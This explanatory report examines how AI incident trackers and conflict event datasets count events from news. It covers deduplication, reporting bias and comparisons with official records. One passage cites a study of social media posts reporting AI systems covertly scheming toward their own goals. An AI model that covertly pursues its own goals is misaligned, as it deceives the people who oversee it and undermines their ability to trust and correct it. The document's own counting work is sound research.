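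**Near-identical text** requires a measure of similarity. A common method cuts each text into overlapping sequences of words, called shingles, and compares the two sets. "The chatbot doubled her dose" contains four two-word shingles: "the chatbot", "chatbot doubled", "doubled her" and "her dose". If an editor changes "her" to "the", two of the four survive. With every shingle weighted equally, the cosine similarity is

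2 / (√4 × √4) = 0.5

In a 500-word article, the same edit would leave the similarity above 0.99, so a high threshold still catches lightly edited copies. But an English rewrite of a Portuguese story would share almost no shingles with the original.

**Matching on actor, place and date** ignores the wording and compares the coded fields. Joshi tested a series of such rules on GDELT's protest records for 2020:

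| Records merged if they share | India | United States | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (no merging) | 48,693 | 218,947 | 2,590 |
| article, place, event type and date | 31,140 | 148,861 | 1,714 |
| article, place and event type, on any date | 30,898 | 148,020 | 1,704 |
| actors, place, event type and date, after the previous step | 17,920 | 84,825 | 1,188 |
| actors, place and event type on any date, after the same step | 12,860 | 46,153 | 863 |

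The last rule would merge a farmers' protest in Delhi in January with one there in December. It cuts the US total by a further 46%, but many of the removed records are probably separate protests, since American cities saw repeated marches in 2020. The rule also affects comparisons between countries. The US count is 4.7 times India's if records must share a date to be merged, and 3.6 times if they need not. Joshi listed checking the merged records by hand as a next step.

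AIM uses **embeddings with a model's judgment**. Comparing meanings instead of words can link an English rewrite to a Portuguese original and, in principle, a lawsuit to the overdose it concerns. But AIM considers only ten candidates per new event, so it may miss matches on popular subjects. If it already holds 50 records about lawsuits over chatbots, the right one may rank eleventh and never be compared. Each missed match then adds another similar summary that competes for the ten places.

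### Splitting one event and merging two

Every method sometimes splits one event into several records and sometimes merges different events into one. *A Novel Method for News Article Event-Based Embedding* (2024) gives an example of splitting from GDELT, where two very similar articles about Iranian meddling in the 2020 US election share no event in the database.

Splitting and merging errors can cancel in the total. For example, a tracker covering 100 events might split 20 into two records each, merge 40 into 20 pairs, and record the other 40 correctly. It would have 40 + 20 + 40 = 100 records, although only 40 of them would match events one-to-one. If there are 100 events again the next year, but journalists follow stories for longer, the tracker might split 40 and still merge 40. It would then have 80 + 20 + 20 = 120 records and show 20% growth that did not occur.

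Splitting therefore exaggerates growth when coverage becomes longer or more varied. Merging hides growth when events become more frequent. For example, a rule might merge crashes by the same company's robotaxis in the same city on the same day. If crashes rise from one every second day to three a day, the true number grows sixfold, from about 180 a year to about 1,100. The recorded number only doubles, because it cannot exceed one a day. Some index makers impose such a cap on purpose.

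Identifying articles that report the same event can take a lot of work. In *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets*, a study of violence in Colombia, Anderson, Benítez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini read 235,000 scanned newspaper articles from 1992 to 2022 and answer questions about each. They discarded 59,380 articles that covered several events, assuming that the newspapers had also reported those events separately. To learn what duplicates look like, they labeled 2,245 articles by hand. Of these, 734 covered 189 events, so 545 articles, or 24% of those labeled, were duplicates.

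They then trained a classifier on pairs of articles, using the similarity of the texts, the number of days between them, and whether the places and armed groups matched. On a test set with equal numbers of duplicate and distinct pairs, it classified 83% of pairs correctly. It recognized 95% of the duplicate pairs (its sensitivity) and 72% of the distinct pairs (its specificity).

Those figures overstate how well the classifier would work on a real archive, where pairs of articles about different events far outnumber duplicates. A hypothetical month with 300 articles has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. If the articles repeat each other about as often as in the labeled sample, roughly 150 of those pairs are duplicates. At 95% sensitivity the classifier would find about 142 of them, but at 72% specificity it would also link about 12,500 pairs of articles about different events.

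Anderson and colleagues linked two articles only if the classifier gave the link a probability of at least 0.95, a threshold they chose because it produced about the same rate of duplicates as their hand labeling. They also required every article in a group to match every other. Otherwise, if article A matched B and B matched C, all three would become one event even if A and C had little in common, and a long guerrilla campaign could be counted as a single attack. The final step removed 27% of the articles and left 78,685 events.

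Choosing the threshold this way makes the total about right on average, but it does not ensure that the software groups the right articles together or that the total is right in every year. Someone using the data to measure a trend would want to know the duplicate rate in each of the four hand-labeled periods, and whether the software reproduced the differences between them.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected posts on X in which users shared evidence of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals or behaving in related ways. To remove duplicates, they used software to group 895 reports by meaning, applied a 60-day window and reviewed the results by hand. This left 698 incidents, 22% fewer. They acknowledge that the procedure can miss duplicates and merge separate incidents.

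The windows in these studies range from 24 hours for Hong and colleagues to a month in Colombia, 60 days for Shaffer Shane and colleagues, and a year in Joshi's last rule. A short window splits a long-running story into several events, and a long one merges similar events. The best length therefore depends on how long the press follows a typical case, which can be years for a chatbot lawsuit.

### From 379,747 records to 3,564 protests

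Duplicates and false positives usually come together, and cleaning a dataset of both can take a whole research team. Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, wanted a list of the main protests in Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Romania and the UK from 2015 to 2020. They started from GDELT and worked through these steps:

1. They extracted all 379,747 records with a protest code, and more than 1.36 million web addresses of articles linked to them.
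2. Four people read the articles behind 1,000 random records. They could confirm 448 as protests.
3. The team trained classifiers on GDELT's own fields, such as tone and number of articles. None could reliably separate the 448 from the other 552.
4. They downloaded the articles themselves, translated them into English and counted words such as "march" and "strike". With this information a classifier reached a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.83.
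5. They applied it to the roughly 146,000 records with at least eight articles each, and it accepted 91,721.
6. This was still too many to read, so they kept only records with at least eleven articles. The classifier accepted 6,190 of these, and human coders confirmed 3,564.

Most of GDELT's records dropped out because too few articles mentioned them, so the final list being less than 1% of the original does not mean that the other 99% were false. If the 44.8% from the random sample holds for the whole set, about 170,000 records described real protests, though many presumably described the same ones.

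Hoffmann and colleagues used repeated coverage as evidence that a protest was real and important, which makes sense for finding the biggest protests but would not work for measuring a trend. If the volume of news grows, a march that would have drawn eight articles in 2015 might draw twelve in 2020, and only the 2020 march would make the list. These steps also judge each record on its own, so several records of one march could all pass.

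### Chatbot self-harm in AIM

The clearest evidence on duplicates in an AI tracker comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who searched both AIM's US records and the AIID for chatbot self-harm cases. In AIM, they found 8 matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite stories, which describe a general pattern instead of one case, and merged duplicates, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

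| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, matching records | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| AIM, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AIID, matching records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |

The number of records per case rose from 8 to about 26. Had it stayed at 8, the growth in records would have matched the growth in cases. The 9.6-fold growth in records is therefore a threefold growth in cases multiplied by a 3.2-fold growth in records per case, and on a logarithmic scale the second factor accounts for slightly more than half of the rise. Mengesha and colleagues do not report how many of the removed records were composite stories and how many were duplicates, so the 3.2-fold increase includes both.

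The threefold growth in cases is uncertain. If the true rate had been the same in both years, four cases would split at least 3 to 1 in favor of 2025 about 31% of the time. The AIID's cases also tripled, which offers some support, but the two trackers draw on many of the same news stories. AIM also had half as many individual cases in 2025 as the AIID, despite having several times as many records overall.

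Many of AIM's matching records concerned lawsuits, and articles published after its four-day window are likely to enter as new events. The window suits the rapid copying that Cagé and colleagues measured, in which outlets reproduce a story within minutes or hours, but it does not suit court cases. Mengesha and colleagues note that articles about an incident often appear months or even years later, and they conclude that the window probably has a real effect on AIM's counts.

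Late articles can create a rising trend even if the number of new cases per year and the way journalists cover them stay the same. Suppose ten new cases happen every year, and each adds one record in its own year and, because of court dates, two more in each of the next two years. The tracker would show 10 records in year one, 30 in year two, and 50 in every year after that. This start-up effect applies to any new kind of harm that ends up in court. Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide are recent enough that AIM's counts for 2024 and 2025 may still reflect it.

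A longer window would help but would also cause more wrong merges. The AIID avoids the problem because its editors group late reports by hand, but AIM would have to do that for more than 20 new records a day. With less work, the OECD could draw a random sample of, say, 200 records from each year, group them into cases by hand and publish the number of records per case. Readers could then divide each year's total by that year's figure.

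Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that counts some incidents several times probably gives a reasonable lower bound on most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. They are probably right about the level, since their own estimate of undesirable chatbot conversations about self-harm runs into the millions, far above 77. But a lower bound does not measure growth, so the ninefold rise in AIM's records does not show how quickly the harm increased.

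## Comparison with independent records

Correcting errors and merging duplicates improves a tracker's existing records but cannot add events that no journalist covered. To learn how many events are missing, and whether the missing share changes over time, researchers need an independent record, meaning a list of the same kind of events compiled without using the news. Few such lists exist. Conflict researchers gained one when WikiLeaks published internal military logs from the war in Afghanistan. For AI, the closest thing is the set of collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars.

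### How accurate the news was about attacks in Afghanistan

Nils Weidmann's *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data* checks two "hard facts" in news reports, the location of an event and its severity, against internal military logs. American and coalition forces had recorded attacks in these logs with GPS coordinates and casualty numbers. Weidmann started with deadly clashes between the Taliban and coalition forces in 2008 and 2009 that UCDP had coded from international news. He then found the same clashes in the logs, which gave him 1,077 matched pairs.

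News reports placed only about half the events within 15 km of where the logs did, according to Weidmann's summary in Good Authority, a political science site. The location errors were larger in thinly populated areas and smaller for roadside bombs than for gunfights. He suggests that the number of witnesses explains both patterns, since people can safely look at the site of a bomb after it explodes. Casualty figures agreed in about half the cases, and when they disagreed, the news figures were as likely to be too low as too high.

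Overcounts and undercounts of similar size largely cancel in a total, so a yearly death toll compiled from news reports could be roughly right even though half of the individual figures are wrong. The link between witnesses and accuracy is less reassuring for AI trackers, because many AI harms have fewer witnesses than a rural ambush. For example, a job applicant rejected by software may not know that software was involved.

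All 1,077 events had made the news, so the study could not measure how many attacks the press missed. Weidmann examined that problem in a separate study.

### Mobile phones and the reporting of attacks

In 2013, Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach reported that African areas with mobile phone coverage had more political violence. Coverage could plausibly increase or reduce violence. *Mobile phone access and insurgent violence*, a study of Afghanistan, notes that phones help insurgents coordinate and detonate bombs remotely, but also help civilians inform on them.

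Phones also help reporters hear about an attack. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2016) compared attacks in the Afghan military logs with international news reports and found that attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to be reported. Using the news-reported attacks, he estimated that phone coverage increased violence. In a summary for the journal's website, he writes that the military data would lead to the conclusion that coverage had no effect. The article's abstract is more cautious and attributes the estimated effect "partly" to higher reporting rates.

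A small change in the reporting probability can produce a large false effect. Hollenbach and Pierskalla's later calculations imply that coverage raised the chance of a report in Afghanistan by about seven percentage points. Imagine two regions with 1,000 attacks each, only one of which has phone coverage:

| Chance of a report without coverage | Chance with coverage | Reported attacks | Apparent effect of phones |
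|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 28% | 210 and 280 | 33% more violence |
| 50% | 57% | 500 and 570 | 14% more violence |

The same seven-point change in coverage distorts event counts more than twice as much when the press misses most events. This matters for AI incidents, most of which probably go unreported. If a newsroom hires an AI correspondent or chatbot users start posting screenshots, a rise of a few points in the share reported could look like a surge in incidents.

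Weidmann also proposed a test that needs no military logs. An attack that kills 20 people will make the news with or without phone coverage, so reporting bias should shrink as events become more severe. If the apparent effect of phones shrinks too, bias is a likely cause. He sorted the African events by number of deaths and estimated the effect in successive groups. The effect declined as deaths rose, and he concluded that reporting bias might account for much of Pierskalla and Hollenbach's result.

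Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied in *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data*. Their *Supplementary Appendix* (2017) shows that the test's result depends on which death toll is used to sort events. UCDP publishes a "best" and a "high" estimate for each event. Sorting by the high estimate reproduced Weidmann's pattern in their comparison across places, while sorting by the best estimate did not. Many events tie under either estimate. In 2008, for instance, 161 events had a best estimate of zero deaths and 164 had a best estimate of one. When Hollenbach and Pierskalla followed the same places from 2007 to 2009, the effect of phones rose with severity or stayed flat.

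They also simulated the bias by adding invented, unreported attacks to areas without coverage and estimating the effect again 1,000 times. In the models that followed places over time, the effect stayed positive in 99.8% of runs if the news had captured 95% of the attacks in those areas, and in 86% of runs if it had captured 75%. Placing the invented attacks completely at random lowered the 86% to 66%. The 66% is not very reassuring, since an effect of zero would come out positive about half the time, and a positive estimate can still be much smaller than the original.

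Hollenbach and Pierskalla concede that reporting bias could threaten some of their results if reporting in Africa was as patchy as in Afghanistan. Apart from that case, they find no strong evidence that the link between phones and violence is "wholly an artifact" of reporting. Weidmann claimed only that bias might account for much of the link, so the two positions are compatible. Without military logs for Africa, neither side can determine how much of the link is due to bias.

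Croicu and Kreutz (2017), in *Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence*, used another method to study African reporting without logs. They used the precision of each event's date to measure how much information reached the press, and found that access to communication technology improved that precision.

The severity test would be easy to try on an AI tracker. If deaths that reporters link to chatbots doubled while reports of minor chatbot failures rose tenfold, the difference would suggest that much of the growth in minor cases came from increased reporting. This would not be proof, because the actual number of minor failures may grow faster than the number of deaths.

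### Agreement depends on how finely one divides the map

News and logs can match closely for a whole country but poorly for a single district. In 2010, John O'Loughlin and colleagues compared ACLED with the leaked logs and found that the two rose and fell together across Afghanistan and showed the same provinces as violent. Weidmann (2013), in *The higher the better?*, repeated the comparison at finer scales. He kept only deadly clashes between insurgents and government or coalition forces in 2008 and 2009, which left 2,568 events in ACLED and 3,559 in the logs. He then divided the country into areas and the two years into periods, and checked whether each source recorded at least one event in each area during each period.

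For provinces and months, there were 816 combinations:

| | No event in the logs | At least one event in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| No event in ACLED | 263 | 74 |
| At least one event in ACLED | 50 | 429 |

The correlation between two yes-or-no variables compares the cases where they agree with the cases where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the four row and column totals multiplied together:

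(263 × 429 − 74 × 50) / √(337 × 479 × 313 × 503) = 0.68

This is a fairly strong relationship, but it weakened quickly as the areas and periods shrank:

| Area and period | Combinations | Correlation | ACLED's violent cases that the logs confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Province, month | 816 | 0.68 | 90% |
| District, week | 41,392 | 0.29 | about 39% |
| Square of about 20 km, three days | 546,507 | 0.15 | about 19% |

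(The last two percentages follow from the correlations and from the share of violent cases in each source.)

Comparing the sources over larger areas and longer periods hides disagreement. If ACLED records an attack on 3 May and the logs record a different one on 28 May, both still show violence in the province in May. Some of the mismatch at the finest scale comes from location errors, since ACLED often has to place an event in the nearest town. Weidmann argues that location errors cannot explain the mismatch for districts, because news reports usually name the district. He does not assume that the logs are correct, and he advises researchers to run their analyses on both sources.

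An AI tracker with a believable annual worldwide total may therefore be inaccurate about, say, voice-cloning fraud in one country in March. Checking this would require an independent record at that level of detail.

Military logs are available for very few wars. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026), in *The underreported death toll of wars*, surveyed UCDP's coders to estimate how much its data undercount deaths. Such expert judgment can put a range on the undercount, but the coders learned about most of these wars from the same reports used to compile the data.

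### The AIID against California's collision reports

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days or face penalties, so the reports should not depend on whether journalists are interested. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AIID and presents a result unflattering to the database. Co-author Sean McGregor belongs to the organization that maintains the AIID.

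The AIID listed 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, based on 565 reports. The California DMV data contained 793 collisions. Even if all 75 incidents were California collisions, they would equal less than a tenth of the DMV total.

The average delay between an incident and its report in the AIID was 170 days, but the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days. The average is much higher because most reports come quickly and a few come years later.

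They compared the two monthly series from January 2019 onward in three ways.

The monthly counts of collisions and AIID incidents had a correlation of only 0.123, so a straight-line relationship with one series accounts for 1.5% of the variation in the other. The team then shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction, in case news coverage lagged. The strongest correlation, with the AIID series two months behind, was 0.199, or 4% of the variation, and was not statistically significant.

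**Phases.** Abraham and colleagues borrowed from epidemiology the idea that a type of harm passes through phases, and defined six, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". A rule assigns each month a phase based on how high the count is and whether it is rising. The two series received the same phase in 15.3% of months. To find the agreement expected by chance, one multiplies the share of months that each series spends in a phase, then adds up the results for all six phases. This gives 9.7%, and Cohen's kappa is

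(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

That is barely better than chance.

A change point is a month in which the average level of a series shifts. The algorithm divides each series into segments with similar counts, and applies a fixed penalty for each cut to limit the number of segments. It found five change points in the DMV data (April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024) and three in the AIID (February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024). The two series share the change points in February 2021 and November 2024.

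The clearest failure concerns Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. In the DMV data, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AIID's series was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though not significantly. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to a burst of media coverage. Someone relying only on the AIID could have concluded that the roads were becoming more dangerous, even though Cruise had just withdrawn hundreds of cars.

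### Weaknesses in the comparison

The AIID's monthly counts are a poor substitute for the DMV's. But the low scores are partly due to the design of the test, so they do not measure how badly the press covers self-driving car crashes.

The two series would disagree even if both were perfect, because they cover different events. The AIID series includes incidents outside California and some that were not crashes, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

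The AIID's counts are also very small, ranging from 0 to 4 a month and averaging about 0.6. At that level, chance alone hides most of the movement. Suppose the AIID had no bias and recorded each California collision with the same 6% probability. If collisions averaged 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, which would fit a series that peaks at 22, the AIID would average 0.6 a month, as it does. The expected correlation would be

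√[(0.06 × 5²) / (0.06 × 5² + 0.94 × 10)] = 0.37

The tracker has too few records to have scored well, so 0.123 should be compared with about 0.37 rather than with 1, though it is still low by that comparison.

The two-month lag is probably noise. Abraham and colleagues tried 13 shifts, and the best of 13 correlations between two unrelated series of this length would typically be about 0.18. They suggest late reporting explains the lag, but their appendix describes the AIID counts as dated by when each incident happened. Late reporting would then leave recent incidents out of the series without moving older ones to a later month.

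The phase comparison was limited in a similar way. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months that the paper counts, and each of those months automatically received the label "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV series never received that label because it had a collision every month. The two series could therefore agree in at most 39 months, which limits kappa to 0.40 if the chance rate stays the same. They agreed in 13 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

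The shared change points are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. All the dates fall an exact multiple of five months after January 2019, so the software probably considered only every fifth month, which is a default in a popular program for this method. That leaves 14 possible dates. Picking three of them at random for the AIID and five for the DMV would produce at least two shared dates more than a quarter of the time.

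The paper also contains inconsistencies. It gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but reports 85 months. An 85-month series from January 2019 would end in January 2026, eleven months after the AIID data end. If the software filled those extra months with zeros, removing them would raise kappa only to about 0.07, but the effect on the correlation is unknown. The paper says in one place that the DMV recorded between 0 and 22 collisions a month, and in another that it recorded at least one every month. It dates the Cruise dragging case to January 2023 in one list and to October 2023 everywhere else. If the monthly series used the January date, it places the best-known crash of the period nine months too early.

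Matching individual records would avoid most of these problems. Somebody could look up each of the AIID's California crashes in the DMV reports, as Weidmann did with the Afghan logs, and calculate the share of collisions that reached the AIID for each year, company and level of severity. This would show directly whether the reporting probability had changed. With 793 official reports and at most 75 incidents, the matching might take a few days.

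### What readers can recover from the same reports

The AIID's reports contain more information than its monthly counts. Abraham and colleagues asked what people who know the industry could learn by reading them without the DMV data. They set aside Tesla's cases, because a human was supervising the car, and noticed that the remaining incidents outside California came from small test programs. They then assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that the number of incidents depends mainly on how far the cars drive. On that basis, the reports pointed to three turning points:

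- Waymo's first recorded incident in California, in February 2016
- Cruise's first recorded crash in San Francisco, in June 2022, as it expanded there
- the dragging case of October 2023, after which Cruise left the market

Abraham and colleagues say that two of these events correspond to the most important breaks in the DMV series. The match is approximate, because the DMV change points nearest to the two Cruise events, December 2021 and August 2023, fall six months and two months before the events. Still, a reader who knew that Cruise had stopped driving would not have mistaken the news coverage of late 2023 for a rise in crashes.

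The exercise demonstrates the method but does not test it, because the people who read the reports had also analyzed the DMV data and already knew the industry's history. A fair test would have outside experts write down their turning points before seeing any official figures. The exercise also assumes that cars do not become more dangerous, which is a problem because readers who assume this will attribute any rise in crashes to more driving, and could miss the faulty software update that a safety tracker should catch. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the reading identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. The same paper studies deepfakes, for which there is no official count to check the experts' judgments against.

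### What company filings leave out

Official documents can also miss events that the news covers. Allmendinger and colleagues, who matched incidents from three databases to the risk warnings in companies' US securities filings, had filings from both before and after 1,901 incidents. They checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk:

| When the company's filings mentioned the risk type | Incidents | Share |
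|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Mentioning a type of risk is a lenient standard because one general sentence about flawed algorithms can cover many incidents. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases (1.7%).

The omissions reflect the purpose of the filings, which is to tell investors about risks that matter to them. The filings omitted the risk type in 33% of incidents involving failures and security weaknesses in a company's own systems, but in 98% (165 of 169) of incidents involving damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation and surveillance, or the concentration of power. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of. The same month, changes to Google's search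 algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet's filings mentioned no such risk before or after. That harm fell on the outlets and their readers, who had little power to make it expensive for Alphabet.

A company's size also affects what it discloses. Amazon's filings had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because even a serious warehouse injury is small relative to Amazon's finances. Journalists do not judge incidents by that standard, so the news is often the only public record of such cases.

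Attention to AI also affects what companies disclose in filings. The share of incidents involving a risk type that the company's filings did not disclose fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but mostly not because companies learned from their own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases in which a company began disclosing a type of AI risk. Only 6% came within a year after the company had an incident of that type, while 27% came in the first quarter of 2024, the first season of annual reports after a full year of ChatGPT. A trend line of AI warnings in filings would have jumped that quarter for much the same reason as one based on news.

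The 50% figure depends on how finely one sorts the risks. The share missed falls to 42% with seven broad categories in place of 24 types, and to 26% if any mention of harm from AI counts as a match. The sample is also unusual. It leaves out 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents in the databases because they involved no company that files with the US regulator, and companies such as OpenAI do not file. Malicious use of AI makes up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of those in the comparison, largely because many reports of fraud and deepfakes do not name the company whose system the culprit used.

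Unlike the DMV's reports, the filings do not list events, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of incidents the press covers. All 9,001 incidents came from databases that depend on media coverage, and an incident that appeared in neither the news nor a filing is missing from every figure in the study.

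## Which languages and countries the data sees

Both comparisons between AI incidents and official records used American documents, and the United States has more records in the largest news datasets than any other country. An incident in another country can be missed at several stages, each of which needs a different remedy.

Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people in certain postcodes. No victim has the money to pursue a claim, no journalist reports the pattern, and the system is eventually retired without anyone naming the problem. Even if a local reporter had covered it, a tracker could have lost the case or its details:

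- The tracker's collection might not include the reporter's outlet.
- It might include the outlet but not translate the language.
- Its software might misread the translation and discard the story as unrelated to AI.
- It might take its summary from larger outlets, whose shorter versions leave out the postcodes.

The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose journalists report 40% of such cases, the collection includes the outlets that covered half of those, translation preserves 80% of the stories, and the classifier accepts 80% of what remains. The tracker then records 13% of the cases (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8). A perfect classifier would raise this only to 16%, while adding the missing outlets would raise it to 26%.

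Outlet rankings also affect what a record contains, because AIM summarizes only the three articles whose outlets rank highest in their own countries. The OECD says this balances popularity with fair geographical representation, and it stops American newspapers from displacing Portuguese ones. But within Portugal it favors the national press. Only the local paper described the patient in the Porto overdose, and it would probably have dropped out of the top three if a third national outlet had covered the story.

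### What "100% coverage" means

In *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database*, Hong and colleagues looked for 245 standard country and region codes in GDELT, found all of them, and reported 100% global coverage. A country needs only one record to pass this test. That record could come from a foreign newspaper or be a mistake, such as a story about the US state of Georgia filed under the country.

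Ten countries supply 51.7% of the records. The United States has the most, followed by the United Kingdom and then Russia. India, China and Israel come next, ahead of Nigeria and France, and Canada and Australia complete the ten. Their combined share is close to their share of the world's population, which is nearly half and mostly in India and China, but records are not proportional to population within the group. Israel, with about ten million people, has more records than Nigeria, with over 200 million, and the United Kingdom has more than India. Some of this reflects real differences, since wars and diplomacy are not spread evenly either.

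Hong and colleagues also found that about 56% of the records from English articles were accurate, compared with 53% of those from other languages. Even if the 1,200 sampled records were split evenly between the two groups, chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in ten, so the audit is weak evidence that GDELT codes other languages worse. The audit also covered only existing records, so it could not count as an error a Hindi article that GDELT failed to turn into a record.

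Before 2020, the UK's Office for National Statistics assessed GDELT as a possible source of data on disasters. It found that Western media, especially American media, were overrepresented, and it could not tell whether GDELT had any specific quality checks. It still thought the data could be useful in places with few official death records and for small events that only local papers cover. In its first comparison, GDELT and a global disaster database agreed on which disasters had happened and where. But that comparison covered only UK disasters in December 2015, and the UK is among the countries GDELT covers most heavily.

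### Events far from the capital

News coverage also varies within a country. Demarest and Langer (2019), in *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets*, point out that civil wars often break out in rural areas far from the seat of government, where communications are poor. In Afghanistan, the press was more likely to report attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage. They also report that national papers in Pakistan and Nigeria yielded more events than international sources, and that district papers in Indonesia yielded more than provincial ones. In Argentina, Mexico and Paraguay, international papers reported far fewer protests than national papers did, partly because the international papers paid different amounts of attention to each country. Ranking the three countries by the protests reported in international news would therefore partly measure foreign editors' interest in them.

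Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets*, tried three ways of recovering missing events.

The team first compared two news agencies' photo and video archives with ACLED's records of protests and riots in eleven countries. A wire service reporter had told them that cameras may cover a protest of fifteen people, while a written story usually needs thousands. The archives added few events, from just under 1% in Myanmar to about 4% in Nicaragua, but the added events were more often peaceful.

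Local sources added far more. For Israel and the Palestinian territories, *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets* used a Hebrew news site, government records and lists kept by organizations on both sides. ACLED and two other datasets together held 4,516 relevant attacks from 2000 to early 2023, excluding military operations. The local sources added 4,191. The existing datasets had 72% of the fatal attacks but only 50% of the others, and almost none in which the attackers used rocks. They covered attacks inside Israel better than those in the West Bank, and attacks by Palestinians better than attacks by Israelis. One likely reason is that ACLED, according to a note in the paper, used Arabic but not Hebrew sources for the area. The governments and advocacy groups behind the local records may also exaggerate or play down violence.

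Finally, the team paid seven freelance journalists in five countries to log every relevant event they heard about, whether or not anyone would publish it. Some events were hard to match with ACLED, so the results are ranges:

| Country | Events the journalists logged | Of these, missing from ACLED | Events ACLED had | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 31 | 18–20 | 24 | 75–83% |
| Pakistan | 184 | 113–140 | 587 | 19–24% |
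| Mozambique | 18 | 4–9 | 30 | 13–30% |
| Peru | 34 | 19–21 | 169 | 11–12% |
| South Africa | 19 | 7–10 | 194 | 4–5% |

(The counts of missing events follow from the published percentages.)

The increase understates how much ACLED missed, because one or two journalists can hear about only some of the events. The share of their events that ACLED already had is a better guide. In Pakistan, ACLED had 44 to 71 of 184, or 24% to 39%. If the journalists had heard about events at random, this would imply a true total of roughly 1,500 to 2,450, against ACLED's 587. But they did not hear about events at random, since many of their additions came from Balochistan, a remote province under strict army control. The national shortfall is therefore probably smaller than this estimate implies.

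A journalist also told Shaver and colleagues that attacks on soldiers in Burkina Faso no longer make international headlines because they happen so often. If editors come to treat AI fraud the same way, a country's count could fall as the fraud becomes routine.

### What Event Registry collects

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, not GDELT. Kwak and An (2016), in *Two Tales of the World*, compared the two services on the first day of each month from March to December 2015:

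| | GDELT | Event Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 64 a day on average | 14 |
| News sites | 63,268 | 20,754 |
| Articles in English | 40.6% | 51.8% |
| Articles in Arabic | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| Articles in Chinese | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Articles in Portuguese | 2.4% | 3.8% |

Hindi was not among the top ten languages in either GDELT or Event Registry. The two services shared 13,867 sites, but their ten most prolific sites did not overlap. GDELT's top ten included the *Daily Mail* and Reuters, while Event Registry's included a news site from Burkina Faso and a German site about health insurance.

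When Kwak and An ranked countries by how many of each news supplier's articles mentioned them, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.867. This suggests that a tracker's ranking of countries might stay much the same if the tracker changed suppliers. Both rankings could still be wrong, because journalists at very different outlets may neglect the same places. The suppliers might also disagree on a narrow subject such as AI harm, where many countries have only a few articles.

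A newer comparison also found little overlap between collections. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) compared GDELT with a public archive of news pages for the first half of 2023. Each held around 100 million articles, but only 5.4% of the sites appeared in both. English articles made up 36% of GDELT and 44% of the archive. The paper's list of top sites keeps the "www" in some of the archive's addresses but in none of GDELT's, so the comparison may have treated some identical sites as different and understated the overlap.

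It is less clear which languages AIM covers today. An older OECD page describes Event Registry's daily articles as English, but the OECD's current description of the method does not name a language.

### AI incidents outside English

The databases compiled by people draw on a narrower range of sources. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AIID's reports come almost exclusively from English-language media, and a single prolific submitter often supplies many of the reports on one incident. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that three countries account for 60% of the incidents in AIAAIC.

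Studies that pool the databases have the same problem. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. They warn that all three of their sources rely mainly on English-language reporting, so the results are not global. They did not record the country of each incident, so readers can't tell from their data how large the gap in coverage is.

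Chinese is the language with the most evidence. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built an incident dataset from sources that include 8.8 million Chinese-language news articles from 2023, trending topics from platforms such as Weibo and Douyin, and 2.98 million negative articles about AI bought from a commercial supplier of Chinese news. The purchased articles average about 110,000 a month. Many will be commentary or copies, so they could cover far fewer incidents, but a tracker that uses mainly English sources would miss most of this material.

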